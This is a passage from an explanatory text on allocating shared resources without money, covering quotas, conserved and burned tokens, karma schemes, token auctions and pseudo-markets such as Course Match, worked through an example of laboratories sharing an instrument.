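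In the two-laboratory example, each lab must claim "urgent" in exactly half the rounds. If only one lab claims urgency, it gets the instrument. Otherwise a coin toss decides. Here is a possible sequence of four rounds, assuming the labs know all their values in advance.

| Round | Lab A's value | Lab B's value | Lab A's claim | Lab B's claim | Instrument goes to | Average value produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
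| 1 | 5 | 5 | urgent | urgent | coin toss | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | not urgent | urgent | Lab B | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | urgent | not urgent | Lab A | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | not urgent | not urgent | coin toss | 3 |

Lab B has urgent work in three rounds but only two claims, so it leaves one of those rounds, chosen at random, unclaimed. The total is 18 on average, compared with 20 for an efficient allocation and 14 for a coin toss in every round.

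Neither lab gains by moving its claims to less urgent rounds. If the other lab is equally likely to claim any given round, a claim raises the chance of winning that round from 1/4 to 3/4. That increase is worth 2.5 in an urgent round and only 0.5 in any other.

The general argument relies on the mechanism applying an efficient rule. Suppose an agent could gain by swapping its reports between two decisions. The other agents would face the same mix of reports as before, so on average they would be unaffected. The designer could then have built the swap into the rule and helped one agent without hurting anyone, so the rule would not have been efficient.

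The remaining loss comes from labs whose urgent rounds don't add up to exactly half. Say a lab has to misreport in a fraction m of its rounds on average. Its value is then 5 − 4m on average when it claims urgency and 1 + 4m when it doesn't. The instrument goes to a lab claiming urgency in three rounds out of four, so the average value is

¾(5 − 4m) + ¼(1 + 4m) = 4 − 2m

With two rounds, a lab's values differ half the time, and it can then report both honestly. When they are the same, it must misreport one. The expected share of misreports, m, is therefore 1/4, and the average is 3.5, which already recovers half the loss.

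| Rounds linked | Share of rounds misreported | Average value per round |
|---|---|---|
| None (coin toss) | – | 3.00 |
| 2 | 25% | 3.50 |
| 4 | 19% | 3.63 |
| 10 | 12% | 3.75 |
| 100 | 4% | 3.92 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 3.97 |

For K rounds, the loss is about 0.8/√K, consistent with the general rate of 1/√K that Jackson and Sonnenschein give. Each lab's own average rises from 1.5 towards 2, so linking the rounds benefits both, whether or not their values are comparable. A lab with a bigger grant gets no extra claims.

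Lab A can secure nearly all of this benefit by itself. Lab B must claim exactly half the rounds whatever its goal, and it doesn't know when Lab A's work is urgent, so on average half of Lab A's claims will be uncontested. With three or more agents, some could coordinate their reports against another, so the mechanism substitutes random reports for any that look too coordinated.

Linking also helps with the bargaining problem in which Myerson and Satterthwaite proved fully efficient trade impossible. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2004), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions (Extended Version)*, let a buyer and a seller negotiate over many items at once. Each must declare itself eager to trade half of them and reluctant to trade the rest. The efficiency loss vanishes as the number of items grows. A seller who values every item highly would still be worse off taking part, so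 the mechanism lets either side withdraw from the whole deal. Withdrawals become rare when there are many items.

The original paper also wrongly stated that agents would misreport as seldom as the quota allows. The error matters only if there are more than two possible values. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"*, show that agents may misreport more often. Suppose a lab with values of 5, 5 and 3 must report 5, 3 and 1 once each. It could do this with one false report, by reporting one of its 5s as a 1. It would rather report that 5 as a 3 and the real 3 as a 1, which takes two false reports but gives the more urgent round the higher report. Ball and colleagues prove that the share of false reports still falls to zero as the number of decisions grows.

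### How fast the loss can shrink

Labs usually learn their needs one round at a time, in which case they can start with a fixed stock of claims and use them up as they go. With two rounds, each lab reports honestly in the first and must use its remaining claim in the second. The first round produces 4 on average and the second 3, so the average per round is again 3.5. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that agents still come close to the efficient outcome over many rounds if they care almost as much about future rounds as about the present one.

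Blanchard and Jaillet ask how well any mechanism without payments can do when needs emerge round by round. With T rounds, the best mechanism's loss per round shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, for any number of agents and any bounded distribution of values. It can't shrink faster than 1/T, except in special cases where even a single round needs no incentives, such as when one agent always has the highest value. The last round alone adds a fixed loss, because the planner has no later rounds in which to reward honesty.

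Where the loss falls between these limits depends mainly on how often agents' values are tied or nearly tied. In a tie, the planner can give the good to either agent without reducing total value, and can use the choice to reward past honesty. The two labs have equal values in half their rounds, so the best mechanism's loss shrinks nearly as fast as 1/T. The quota's loss shrinks more slowly because it settles ties by coin toss instead. If Lab B's values were 2 and 4 instead of 1 and 5, the labs would never tie, and no mechanism's loss could shrink faster than 1/√T.

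A simple rule shows how ties help. Suppose a lab that wins because it alone claimed urgency must let the other lab win the next round in which their claims match. The first lab then gives up a coin toss for an instrument worth 3 on average, so it loses 1.5. If neither lab already owes the other a round, claiming urgency raises a lab's chance of winning now by one half, which is worth 2.5 if the work is urgent and 0.5 if it isn't. A lab therefore claims urgency only when it is true. Honesty is still best when there are debts, and the instrument always goes to a lab with the highest value. The rule can fail only near the end, when there may be too few rounds left to settle debts.

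Blanchard and Jaillet's mechanism is more general. It tracks the future benefit it has promised each agent, lowering the promise after the agent reports a high value and raising it after a low one. When values vary smoothly, near-ties are common enough to bring the loss close to 1/T.

### Setting the quota

Under a quota, Lab A can choose its most urgent rounds without knowing anything about Lab B, but the designer needs to know how often each lab's work is urgent.

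Suppose the designer lets each lab claim urgency in half the rounds, but Lab A's work is actually urgent 80% of the time and Lab B's only 20%. Over many rounds, Lab A runs short of claims and has to report many urgent rounds as ordinary, while Lab B uses its spare claims on work that could wait. The average value is about 3.4, compared with 4.36 under an efficient allocation. Giving Lab A the instrument every time would produce 4.2, so the wrong quotas are worse than ignoring Lab B. Quotas of 80% and 20% would bring the average close to 4.36.

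Asking the labs how often their work is urgent doesn't solve the problem, because each has a reason to exaggerate. A higher quota gives a lab the instrument more often, so quotas of 80% and 20% would give it to Lab A in 80% of rounds. Past claims don't show how often a lab's work is urgent either, because a lab uses exactly its quota whatever its needs. Even a correct quota can become outdated if a lab's workload changes.

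The faster mechanisms need even more information. Blanchard and Jaillet's planner must know the distribution of each agent's values in some detail to come close to the best possible rate, while the slower 1/√T guarantee requires only an estimate of each agent's gain under the efficient allocation. Tokens relax the quota by letting agents choose how much to bid in each round. Karma schemes let agents earn tokens when they give way, which avoids having to estimate anyone's needs in advance.

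## Conserved tokens and what budget balance means for them

A quota of claims is a crude kind of token system, but every claim costs the same, and a spent claim disappears. Tokens let the price change from round to round and, unlike a quota, raise the question of who should receive the payment.

### What conservation requires

*Designing a Token Economy* (2026) gives an accounting identity for the supply of any token:

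supply now = supply before + tokens issued − tokens burned

Tokens are conserved if their supply stays constant because all tokens spent go back to the participants. Charges and credits then add up to zero, so conservation is budget balance counted in tokens. A system that burned 20 tokens spent by Lab A and issued 20 new ones to Lab B would also conserve tokens, because the net effect is a transfer from Lab A to Lab B.

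*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) describes designs that collect payments in a common pool and share them out later, for example every night. Until then, the agents hold fewer tokens than they started with, so the total is constant only if it includes the pool. Because the tokens come in whole units, 20 tokens shared among three labs would give each lab 6 and leave 2 in the pool for next time.

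Money can be conserved just as tokens can. When friends play cards for cash, the game only moves the cash between them. But cash buys things elsewhere and players can bring more from home, so wealth affects who can keep playing. Tokens keep wealth out because they are useless outside the mechanism and, in karma schemes, because agents may not sell them.

A voucher also has a restricted use, but it entitles its holder to a particular good and drops out of circulation once the seller redeems it. Tradable permits can be sold for money, so wealth again affects who gets access. With tradable road credits, for example, an authority periodically issues rights to use a road. Drivers who stay off the road can sell their credits, but as Elokda and colleagues point out, wealthy drivers keep their advantage because they can buy more.

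A burned token is destroyed when its holder spends it, so the supply falls unless someone issues new ones. The supply of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, for example, can rise or fall. *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* (2020) put its growth from newly issued coins at roughly 4% and noted that burning a large part of users' fees could make the supply shrink.

### Where a spent token can go

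The token can go to whoever provides the good. In *Designing Practical Distributed Exchange for Online Communities* (2011), members of a community do services for one another, and for each service the member who asked gives exactly one token to the member who helped. Nobody can borrow, so a member who never helps eventually runs out of tokens. The transfer limits requests and rewards the provider, but the reward works only if the provider will later want something itself. If a university owned an instrument and collected its labs' tokens, it would have no use for them, and keeping them would have the same effect as burning them.

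The winner's tokens can go to the losers. In the simplest rule that Elokda and colleagues study, two agents meet, for example two cars at an intersection, and both bid. The higher bidder goes first and pays its bid directly to the other as compensation for giving way, so the system needs no central account.

Everyone, including the winner, can share the payment, and the shares need not be equal. In *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025) divide each day's payments in proportion to fixed "access rights". The American charity network Feeding America similarly bases each food bank's share on the number of clients it serves.

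Tokens can also disappear when spent. *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* (Csóka, 2026) analyses an auction in which each agent starts with a budget, the highest bidder wins, and the winning bid disappears.

Suppose three labs hold 60, 30 and 10 tokens, and Lab A wins the instrument at a price of 20. The table shows their balances afterwards.

| Where the 20 tokens go | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Total | Lab C's share of all tokens |
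|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (burned) | 40 | 30 | 10 | 80 | 12.5% |
| Equally to all three labs | 46.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 100 | 16.7% |
| Equally to the two losers | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| To Lab B, as the provider | 40 | 50 | 10 | 100 | 10% |

Lab C started with 10% of the tokens. Under burning, its share rises to 12.5% although it receives nothing, because its 10 tokens are now part of a smaller total. It gains most when the losers split the payment, though its share would have risen to 30% if it had been the provider. How much a token-poor agent gains from losing a round therefore depends on where the payment goes.

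### Why burning amounts to a refund

Suppose that after burning Lab A's payment, the system multiplies every balance by 1.25. The balances of 40, 30 and 10 become 50, 37.5 and 12.5, and the total is 100 again. If the labs also multiply all their future bids by 1.25, each lab can still cover every bid it could cover before, and the highest bid is still the highest. The labs get no benefit from the tokens themselves, so each lab is as well off as before. Csóka uses this property to reset the total to 1 after every round.

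Lab A now has 10 more tokens than it had just after the payment, Lab B has 7.5 more and Lab C has 2.5 more. These gains add up to 20, the amount Lab A paid. Burning the payment therefore has the same effect as refunding it to all agents in proportion to what they hold after paying.

In general, if balances total S before the winner pays p, rescaling multiplies each remaining balance by S/(S − p). An agent with x tokens left gains xp/(S − p). The remaining balances sum to S − p, so the gains sum to p.

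*Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2021) makes the same observation about cryptocurrency fees and compares burning to a company buying back its own stock. Shareholders who keep their shares receive no cash, but each then owns a larger fraction of the company.

Burning gives no one any tokens, but its hidden refund favours agents with many of them. Lab A effectively gets back half of its payment of 20, so its share of the tokens falls by 10 percentage points, from 60% to 50%. If Lab B had won at the same price, its share would have fallen by 17.5 points, from 30% to 12.5%. With an equal refund to all three labs, the same payment would lower any winner's share by 13.3 points, whatever its balance.

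The equivalence holds only if tokens are finely divisible, since a balance of 12.5 is impossible in whole units. The labs also have to know how much the total has shrunk to tell how far bids should fall. Csóka assumes that everyone sees all the balances, but publishing the total would be enough.

### Prices fixed in tokens

The argument also requires every quantity in the rules to scale together. If a price is fixed in tokens, it doesn't scale with the rest, so burning tokens has a different effect from refunding them.

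Suppose the instrument costs a flat 20 tokens per round, and the labs again start with 60, 30 and 10. If the system burns payments, Lab A can buy three rounds and Lab B one. After those four sales, Lab A has no tokens and Labs B and C have 10 each, so the instrument stays idle permanently. With proportional refunds, the total stays at 100, and each sale raises the balances of the labs that didn't buy by a quarter. After four sales to the other labs, Lab C has 10 × 1.25⁴, or about 24.4 tokens, which is enough to buy a round for the first time.

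Such a limit can be useful. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) describes a template in which every good removes at least one token from the system. The number of goods therefore cannot exceed the initial number of tokens, which is how the template keeps the total promised within what exists.

*Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (Banerjee, Fikioris and Tardos, 2023) uses the limit on total token spending to protect agents from one another. Agents share a resource such as a telescope and may reserve it for several rounds at once. Without a minimum price, an agent could book a long stretch for few tokens when demand was low and block more valuable work later. So any reservation longer than one round must bid at least a fixed price per round. If there are as many tokens as rounds and the minimum price is 2, all the agents' tokens together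 can pay for at most half the rounds at that price, so long bookings cannot fill the rest. If the system refunded the payments, the agents could spend the same tokens again and book every round.

The drawback is that the designer has to match the price to the supply. *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies* (Lin, Fikioris and colleagues, 2025) studies a mechanism in which each agent either asks for the good or doesn't, and a random draw picks the winner from those who ask. Together, the agents start with one token per round. When k agents ask, the winner pays 8/3 × k/(k + 1) tokens, which is 1.33 if nobody else asked and 1.78 if one other agent did.

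Suppose there are many equal agents, and each asks only in its most valuable rounds, as often as its fair share allows. On average about one agent asks per round, but in 37% of rounds nobody does. Together the agents spend about 0.98 tokens per round, leaving 2% of their tokens unused at the end. Lin and colleagues found that this strategy is not an equilibrium, but becomes one if all prices rise by about 2%. In an auction where agents choose their own bids, they would make a similar correction themselves by bidding a little more.

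Even a small fixed quantity can break the equivalence. In *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (Cai, Li and Wu, 2026), buyers spread tokens over several items, and each buyer wins an item with probability equal to their share of the tokens on it. To ensure that an equilibrium exists, the mechanism adds a few seed tokens to each item on every buyer's behalf. Suppose two buyers bid 4 and 1 tokens on an item, and each has half a seed token on it. The first buyer wins with probability 4.5/6, or 75%. If both bids shrink tenfold but the seeds stay the same, the probability falls to 0.9/1.5, or 60%. If budgets, bids and seeds all shrank tenfold, it would stay at 75%.

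### Why a surplus of tokens is harmless

In the money auction between two labs, the payment of 3 left the group, so the labs kept only 2 of the 5 units of benefit. If Lab A had instead spent 3 tokens that were then destroyed, the labs would have kept all 5. They could use tokens for just as many rounds with 97 in circulation as with 100.

The Green–Laffont theorem doesn't apply here, because a token payment doesn't directly reduce an agent's utility. The payment matters to the agent only because the tokens could have bought later rounds, and those rounds go to other agents instead of being lost. Under free bidding, a designer can therefore refund, burn or keep the tokens without destroying anything of value.

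This advantage has a drawback, because payments that don't hurt reveal less about how much people value an item. Cai and colleagues compare tokens with payments that nobody receives, such as time spent in a queue. Suppose that 100 buyers want one item, and each independently values it at 100 with probability 1% and at 1 otherwise. In a single round, tokens can do no better than a lottery, just as they could do no better than a coin toss for the two labs, so the average benefit is at most 1.99.

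Now suppose the designer requires any buyer who claims a value of 100 to wait, which lowers their benefit by one unit. Such a buyer exists 63% of the time, and the item is worth 99 to the winner after the wait. The average benefit is about 63.

Tokens do better when there are many items, because buyers can concentrate their tokens on the items they value most. Cai and colleagues construct cases in which tokens capture most of the possible benefit (total value minus burned payments), while separate sales with burned payments capture almost none. They prove that the better of the two methods achieves at least about a quarter of the best possible benefit, provided that values are independent and an extra item is never worth more to a buyer who already has more items. Repeated rounds give buyers the same kind of choice between goods, as the quota did for the two labs.

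### What refunds still distort

Refunds can lower the effective price in small groups. Suppose a round is priced at 20 tokens, all agents share the refund equally, and only Lab A wants the instrument. Lab A pays 20 and gets its own share back, so the round costs it a net 10 tokens in a group of two, 13.3 in a group of three and 19.8 in a group of a hundred. If the price is fixed, agents in a small group will therefore request more rounds that nobody needs very much.

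The discount disappears if another lab would have bought the round at the same price. Lab A then receives the refund whether it wins or loses, so winning leaves it a full 20 tokens worse off than losing. Refunding only the losers also removes the discount. Unequal refunds give agents unequal discounts, so an agent entitled to half of all refunds recovers half of what it pays, while one entitled to a tenth recovers a tenth.

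Agents may also bid to increase the refund, as the losing lab did when two labs shared the proceeds of a money auction. *To Spend or to Gain* (Berriaud, Elokda and colleagues, 2024) shows that this also happens with tokens. In its model, drivers bid for places in a priority lane, each winner pays the highest losing bid, and all drivers share the payments equally. With y places, N drivers and a price of p, each driver receives yp/N. The driver with the highest losing bid sets p and so can influence their own refund.

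Suppose three labs bid for one instrument. Lab C has no work this round, and the other two bid 20 and 5. If Lab C bids 0, the price is 5 and its refund is 1.67 tokens. If it bids 19, it still loses, but the price rises to 19 and its refund to 6.33 tokens. As with money, the risk of bidding high is that Lab C wins by mistake.

The possible gain shrinks quickly as the group grows, because the refund is split more ways and the top two rival bids move closer together. Suppose there is one place and rivals' bids are spread evenly between 0 and 100. A loser who always managed to bid just below the winner would gain an average of 11 extra tokens per round in a group of three, 1 in a group of ten, and 0.01 in a group of a hundred.

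With money, sending the payment out of the group restored honest bidding. Burning tokens doesn't do this when bids are free, because it makes each remaining token a larger share of the total, which works like a refund to everyone who still holds tokens. Suppose Lab B has 30 of the 100 tokens and expects to lose to Lab A. If Lab A pays 10, Lab B ends the round with 30 of 90 tokens, or 33.3%. If Lab B bids the price up to 20, it ends with 30 of 80, or 37.5%.

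One way to avoid this is to charge winners their own bids, as Csóka's auction does, since a loser's bid then has no effect on the payment. But agents then have a reason to underbid, as the two labs did under this rule. Another way is to keep the group large. Berriaud and colleagues' proof that the pacing strategy described below is an approximate equilibrium assumes that many auctions run in parallel and any two agents rarely meet.

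### One-off budgets and endless circulation

Many token mechanisms issue a budget once, for a fixed number of rounds. Banerjee et al. and Lin et al. both give each agent its fair share of a total equal to the number of rounds. The budget is easy to explain, and it caps what any agent can take. But the designer must know the number of rounds, and a system with no end date and fixed prices would need an infinite supply. Mistakes are also permanent. A lab that has 30 tokens for 30 weeks and spends 25 in the first week has only 5 for the other 29 weeks.

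The 2025 paper by Elokda and colleagues calls such budgets "open-loop" because nothing replenishes them along the way. Under karma, a lab that has overspent earns tokens back by giving way to others for a while, and no one needs to intervene after the tokens are first issued.

Burning tokens doesn't by itself force a system to end. If the winner of each round pays a fifth of all remaining tokens, 100 tokens shrink to 0.0014 after 50 rounds. The auction still works as it did at the start if agents can bid any amount and divide tokens without limit. It eventually fails if tokens come in whole units or the price is fixed.

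In either system, tokens are worthless after the final round, so agents who know which round is last have no reason to save them. In that round, an agent with 40 tokens and slight need will outbid one with 30 tokens and great need. With conserved tokens, the agents as a group also can't use up their supply. If three labs together start with 100 tokens, they finish with 100, and whichever lab gave way in the last round receives tokens it can't spend. Conserved tokens are therefore better suited to allocations with no announced end, such as daily access to a road.

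The two systems also require different ways of budgeting. With a one-off budget, an agent can aim to spend its balance evenly over the remaining rounds. When payments are returned to the agents, they can't all do this, since one agent's spending is another's income. In the bidding strategy of Berriaud and colleagues, an agent instead aims to match its spending to its refunds. It bids its benefit from winning divided by a number that represents how much a token is worth to it. After each round it raises this number if it spent more than it received and lowers it if it spent less. Doubling everyone's number would halve all the bids and change nothing else, so the level at which prices settle depends on the agents' starting numbers.

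Conservation keeps the group's token budget balanced every round, but an individual agent's income and spending can still differ. Suppose ten drivers equally share the refunds from two places in a priority lane. The place at 8:30 costs 18 tokens and the place at 6:30 costs 1, so each driver receives 1.9 tokens a day. A driver who only wants the 6:30 place gets it every day and still gains 0.9 tokens. As that driver's balance keeps growing, the others have fewer tokens to bid with and prices keep falling. Such a market has no stationary equilibrium of the kind that karma theory relies on. One remedy is to stop refunds to any agent whose balance exceeds a cap.

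## Truthfulness and efficiency when the price is paid in tokens

In a money auction, a lab knows what it gives up by paying, because a euro buys the same things whoever wins the instrument. Spending a token instead reduces the lab's chance of winning later, by an amount that depends on its balance, the number of rounds left and the bids it expects from others. The second-price auction is therefore truthful in money but not in tokens.

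### A two-round example

Suppose Lab A competes with many other labs, and the highest rival bid in each round is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 tokens. The winner pays the second-highest bid, and nobody gets a refund. Winning is worth 5 to Lab A if its work is urgent and 1 if it can wait. The two cases are equally likely, and Lab A learns which applies only when the round begins.

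Tokens left over after the last round are worthless, so Lab A bids its whole balance in that round even if its work can wait. If it has m tokens, where m is at most 10, it wins with probability m/10. Winning is worth 3 on average, so each token is worth 0.3 before the round begins.

If Lab A has 8 tokens in the first round and its work can wait, it gains 1 by winning at a price of p but loses 0.3p later. Winning is worthwhile only if p is below 3.33, so Lab A bids 3.33. If the work is urgent, the same calculation gives a limit of 16.7, more than Lab A has, so it bids all 8.

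With 14 tokens, Lab A can spend 4 without reducing its chance of winning the last round, because the other 10 are enough to win it. Its best bid for work that can wait rises to 7.33. Applying the same reasoning to one more round gives the remaining row of the table.

| Tokens held | Rounds left | Best bid if the work can wait | Best bid if it is urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 2 | 3.33 | 8 |
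| 8 | 3 | 2.24 | 8 |
| 14 | 2 | 7.33 | 10 or more |

The same need leads to four different bids, and the auction is no longer efficient. With two rounds left, a lab with 7 tokens and urgent work bids 7 and loses to a lab with 14 tokens whose work can wait.

The problem is smaller when many rounds remain, because one purchase then barely changes what a token is worth. A lab's best bid is therefore close to a fixed multiple of its value for the item. The pacing strategy of Berriaud and colleagues relies on this, as do most attempts to recover some form of truthfulness.

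### Weaker forms of honesty

The nearest substitute for exact truthfulness is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium of the kind d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet used, in which each agent does best on average by being honest if the others are honest too. The mechanisms described earlier that track promised future benefits achieve this exactly. However, an agent that misjudges its rivals, or expects them to lie, may have reason to lie itself.

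Approximate truthfulness is weaker still, since it allows an agent to gain from lying, but only by a small amount. Blanchard and Jaillet compare their own results with a token mechanism by Artur Gorokh, Siddhartha Banerjee and Krishnamurthy Iyer for agents with a finite list of possible values. Over T rounds, the token mechanism's loss of total value per round shrinks like 1/T, but an agent may gain up to about √(log T/T) per round by lying. If honesty has to be exactly optimal, the loss generally shrinks only like 1/√T. A designer can thus reduce the loss by allowing a larger possible gain from lying.

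An agent's possible gain from misreporting is small per round but not necessarily in total. Leaving out a constant that depends on the setting, the upper limit on this gain is 0.21 per round for 100 rounds and 0.03 for 10,000, so the limit on the total grows from 21 to about 300. The real gains may be much smaller and hard to find. But the efficiency result assumes that agents report honestly, so it doesn't guarantee efficiency if they pursue these gains.

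A third approach relies on the number of agents instead of the number of rounds. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) considers markets where agents pay in tokens at posted prices. At fixed prices, a false report can't get an agent a better bundle, so lying can help only by changing the prices. In a large market one agent hardly affects prices, so the mechanism should be approximately truthful. This argument can apply to a market that runs only once, but it is weak when only two labs share an instrument.

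### From a money mechanism to a token mechanism

Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer (2021), in *From Monetary to Nonmonetary Mechanism Design via Artificial Currencies*, show how to convert any one-shot mechanism that uses money into a repeated mechanism that uses tokens. As the number of rounds grows, the gain from lying and the loss of performance both approach zero.

In the conversion Elokda and colleagues describe, the planner first estimates how much each agent would spend if the auction ran repeatedly for money, then issues each agent a similar number of tokens at the start. In the example of two labs with values of 5 or 1, an honest lab in a second-price auction pays 2.5 on average when both have urgent work, 1 when only its own is urgent, 0 when only the other's is, and 0.5 when neither is. These cases are equally likely, so the average payment is 1 per round, and each lab gets 100 tokens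 for 100 rounds.

The budget then deters lying, as the cost of money did before. Because the money auction is truthful, honest reports maximize an agent's total value minus payments. A lie that raises the agent's total value must therefore raise the agent's payments by at least as much. But an honest agent already expects to spend its whole budget, so it has no tokens left to cover the higher payments.

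This reasoning can fail if one agent's bids affect how fast another runs out of tokens. Suppose the mechanism simply charges second prices in tokens and, like the template in *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria*, treats an agent's reports as 0 once its balance can no longer cover the largest possible payment. Lab B bids honestly, while Lab A bids 4.9 in every round. Lab B still wins whenever its work is urgent, but it pays 4.9 each time, so it spends an average of 2.45 tokens per round instead of 1 and drops out after about 41 rounds. Lab A then gets the other 59 rounds free. Its average value per round is about 2.4, compared with 2 if it had bid honestly.

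*Near-efficient allocation using artificial currency in repeated settings* (2016) uses an all-pay auction with fixed pricing rules. In an all-pay auction, agents pay for their bids whether they win or lose. Applied to the two labs, this gives a price of 1.75 tokens for claiming urgency and 0.25 for not claiming it, which are the average payments each report would bring in the money auction. Lab A can no longer drain Lab B's balance, because each lab's spending depends only on its own reports.

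With 100 tokens, a lab has enough for exactly 50 urgent claims in 100 rounds, since 50 × 1.75 + 50 × 0.25 = 100. The token prices therefore produce the same quota that Jackson and Sonnenschein used to link decisions, and the remaining error from chance shrinks in the same way as the number of rounds grows. With more than two possible values, tokens are more flexible than a quota, because an agent may report the highest value more often than expected if it saves enough tokens in other rounds.

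Gorokh and colleagues prove a stronger result for one particular token mechanism. Its price of anarchy vanishes, meaning that over many rounds even its worst equilibrium comes close to the best possible outcome. The result doesn't depend on agents being honest, but the abstracts of both versions of the paper limit it to two agents.

### What the planner has to know

The planner needs to know the distribution of each agent's values to set the budgets, but sources differ somewhat on how precisely. Berriaud and colleagues object that the conversion produces complex mechanisms and requires exact knowledge of every agent's distribution. The conversion in the 2017 conference version, *From Monetary to Non-Monetary Mechanism Design via Artificial Currencies*, requires only samples from the distributions and about twice the computation of the money mechanism. The 2021 paper has two conversion methods,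 and the more widely applicable one requires more computation and information.

Samples are a weaker requirement, but the designer still has to obtain them. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, point out that past reports are unreliable evidence if the earlier mechanism gave agents a reason to lie. They also explain why the revelation principle, which lets a designer consider only mechanisms with honest reporting, does not help here. For each set of distributions there is a mechanism with an honest equilibrium, but no single mechanism works for all of them.

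Their solution is to audit some winners. An audit reveals how much the winner benefited, but the planner can't take the good back and can only punish the winner with worse treatment in later rounds. The planner also has to estimate how often each agent would win if everyone were honest, and agents may flag estimates they believe are biased. In the resulting equilibrium, the total loss over all rounds stays below a limit that depends on the number of agents but not on the number of rounds. The expected number of audits grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

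This is a strong result for organisations that can check how a resource was used, such as a university reviewing laboratory reports. It is less useful where value depends on personal urgency, as with road space. Dai and colleagues extend the mechanism to audits with random errors or audits that agents can partly distort.

### Equal budgets in a single round

Token markets can also work without repetition if there are several goods to choose from. Cai and colleagues trace such "pseudo-markets" to Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser, who proposed in 1979 that people use an artificial budget to buy chances of getting a position. Leftover tokens are worthless, so each agent buys the best lottery its budget allows.

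Suppose three labs must each take one of three sessions on an instrument. Labs A and B value the morning at 10, the evening at 2 and the night at 0. Lab C values the morning at 10, the evening at 9 and the night at 0. All three rank the sessions the same way, so letting them choose in random order gives each a one-third chance of every session.

Each lab now gets 100 tokens, and the prices are 250 for the morning, 50 for the evening and 0 for the night. A lab that buys a 10% chance of the morning pays 25 tokens. The following purchases use up every budget and fill every session.

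| | Morning | Evening | Night | Value | Value under a random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% | 4 | 4 |
| Lab B | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% | 4 | 4 |
| Lab C | 25% | 75% | 0% | 9.25 | 6.33 |

Lab C gains because it can express how little it minds the evening, and the others lose nothing. No lab envies another, since all have the same budget and each could have bought any other lab's lottery. The market is efficient in the weaker sense that no other lottery would help one lab without hurting another. But like Tokarski's menus, it can't reveal whether one lab's stakes are higher overall, so it doesn't maximise total value.

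A lab can sometimes gain by lying in such a small market. Suppose Lab A claims that the evening is worth 4 to it. The price of the evening then rises to about 86, Lab C has fewer tokens left to spend on the morning, and the morning's price falls to about 214. Lab A gets a 42% chance of the morning, and the true value of what it receives rises from 4 to 4.44. Now suppose there are thirty labs, ten like each of the three, and ten sessions of each kind. If one lab tells the same lie, prices of 250 and 50 still clear the market, and the lab gains nothing.

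Courses create a further difficulty because students want whole schedules and can't take a fraction of a seat. If two students with 100 tokens each want the last seat in a course, both can buy it at a price of 100, and neither can at any higher price. Eric Budish's 2011 solution, approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, gives students slightly different budgets. If one has 101 tokens and the other 100, only the first can buy the seat at a price of 100.5.

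Some courses may end up slightly over or under capacity, but the limit on the combined error depends on the number of courses, not the number of students. With 50 courses and five per student, it is about 11 seats. A student may also prefer someone else's schedule, but removing one course from that schedule is always enough to end the envy.

Many business schools had used a simpler system in which students bid points on individual courses. Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver showed in 2010 that students have to use these bids both to express their preferences and to compete for seats. A student who expects a favourite course to require few points will bid little for it, and the system may then treat it as a low priority. In Budish's market, students only report their preferences. A computer finds the prices and gives each student the best schedule within their budget, so students don't need to guess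 the prices.

The Wharton School adopted a version called Course Match, which handled about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses per semester. Budish, Gérard Cachon and colleagues reported in 2017 that its allocations were efficient and fair over two semesters, and that surveys showed large gains in student satisfaction and perceived fairness. Reported satisfaction is weaker evidence than a measured gain in value, since students with no money at stake cannot show how much better one schedule is than another.

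Budish and Judd Kessler ran a more direct test, in which Wharton students chose between schedules produced by the old and new systems. The students preferred the new schedules and envied one another less. They also made mistakes in reporting their preferences, which harmed the results even though the mechanism rewarded honesty. They found it harder to report how strongly they preferred one course to another than to rank the courses.

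### What credits achieve at any equilibrium

A designer can also stop requiring honest reports and study how well agents do in equilibrium. In November 2026, Cai and colleagues did this for the mechanism in which each buyer's chance of winning an item equals their share of the tokens placed on it.

The better of the credit mechanism and separate auctions with burned payments guarantees 1/3.80, or about a quarter, of the best possible consumer surplus, which is value minus burned payments. The fraction rises to almost a third if an item's value doesn't depend on what else the buyer gets. This guarantee holds in every equilibrium of the credit mechanism.

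The argument for credits treats rivals' average spending on an item as its price. Suppose a buyer with 100 tokens wants a bundle on which rivals spend 100 in total. If the buyer divides its tokens in proportion to their spending, it wins each item with probability at least 100/(100 + 100), or one half. In any equilibrium, the buyer must therefore get at least half the bundle's value, or it would switch to this strategy. Rivals can't make every bundle expensive because their own budgets limit their spending, so credits secure a fixed share of the value that buyers can count on.

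Credits fail to capture value that depends on rare, exceptional need. Cai and colleagues measure what credits can capture by averaging the square root of a buyer's value and then squaring the result. A buyer who always gains 1 scores 1. A buyer who gains 100 with 1% probability and nothing otherwise also gains 1 on average, but scores only 0.01. When the need arises, the second buyer becomes willing to wait longer in a queue, but its credit budget stays the same.

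To get the guarantee, the designer sets each buyer's budget in proportion to this score, which again requires knowing how likely each value is. If buyers look alike in advance, equal budgets are enough and the designer doesn't need this knowledge. The proof also assumes that buyers' values are independent of one another, which is doubtful when, for example, a shortage affects every food bank at once.

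### Airport slots and the limits of a closed economy

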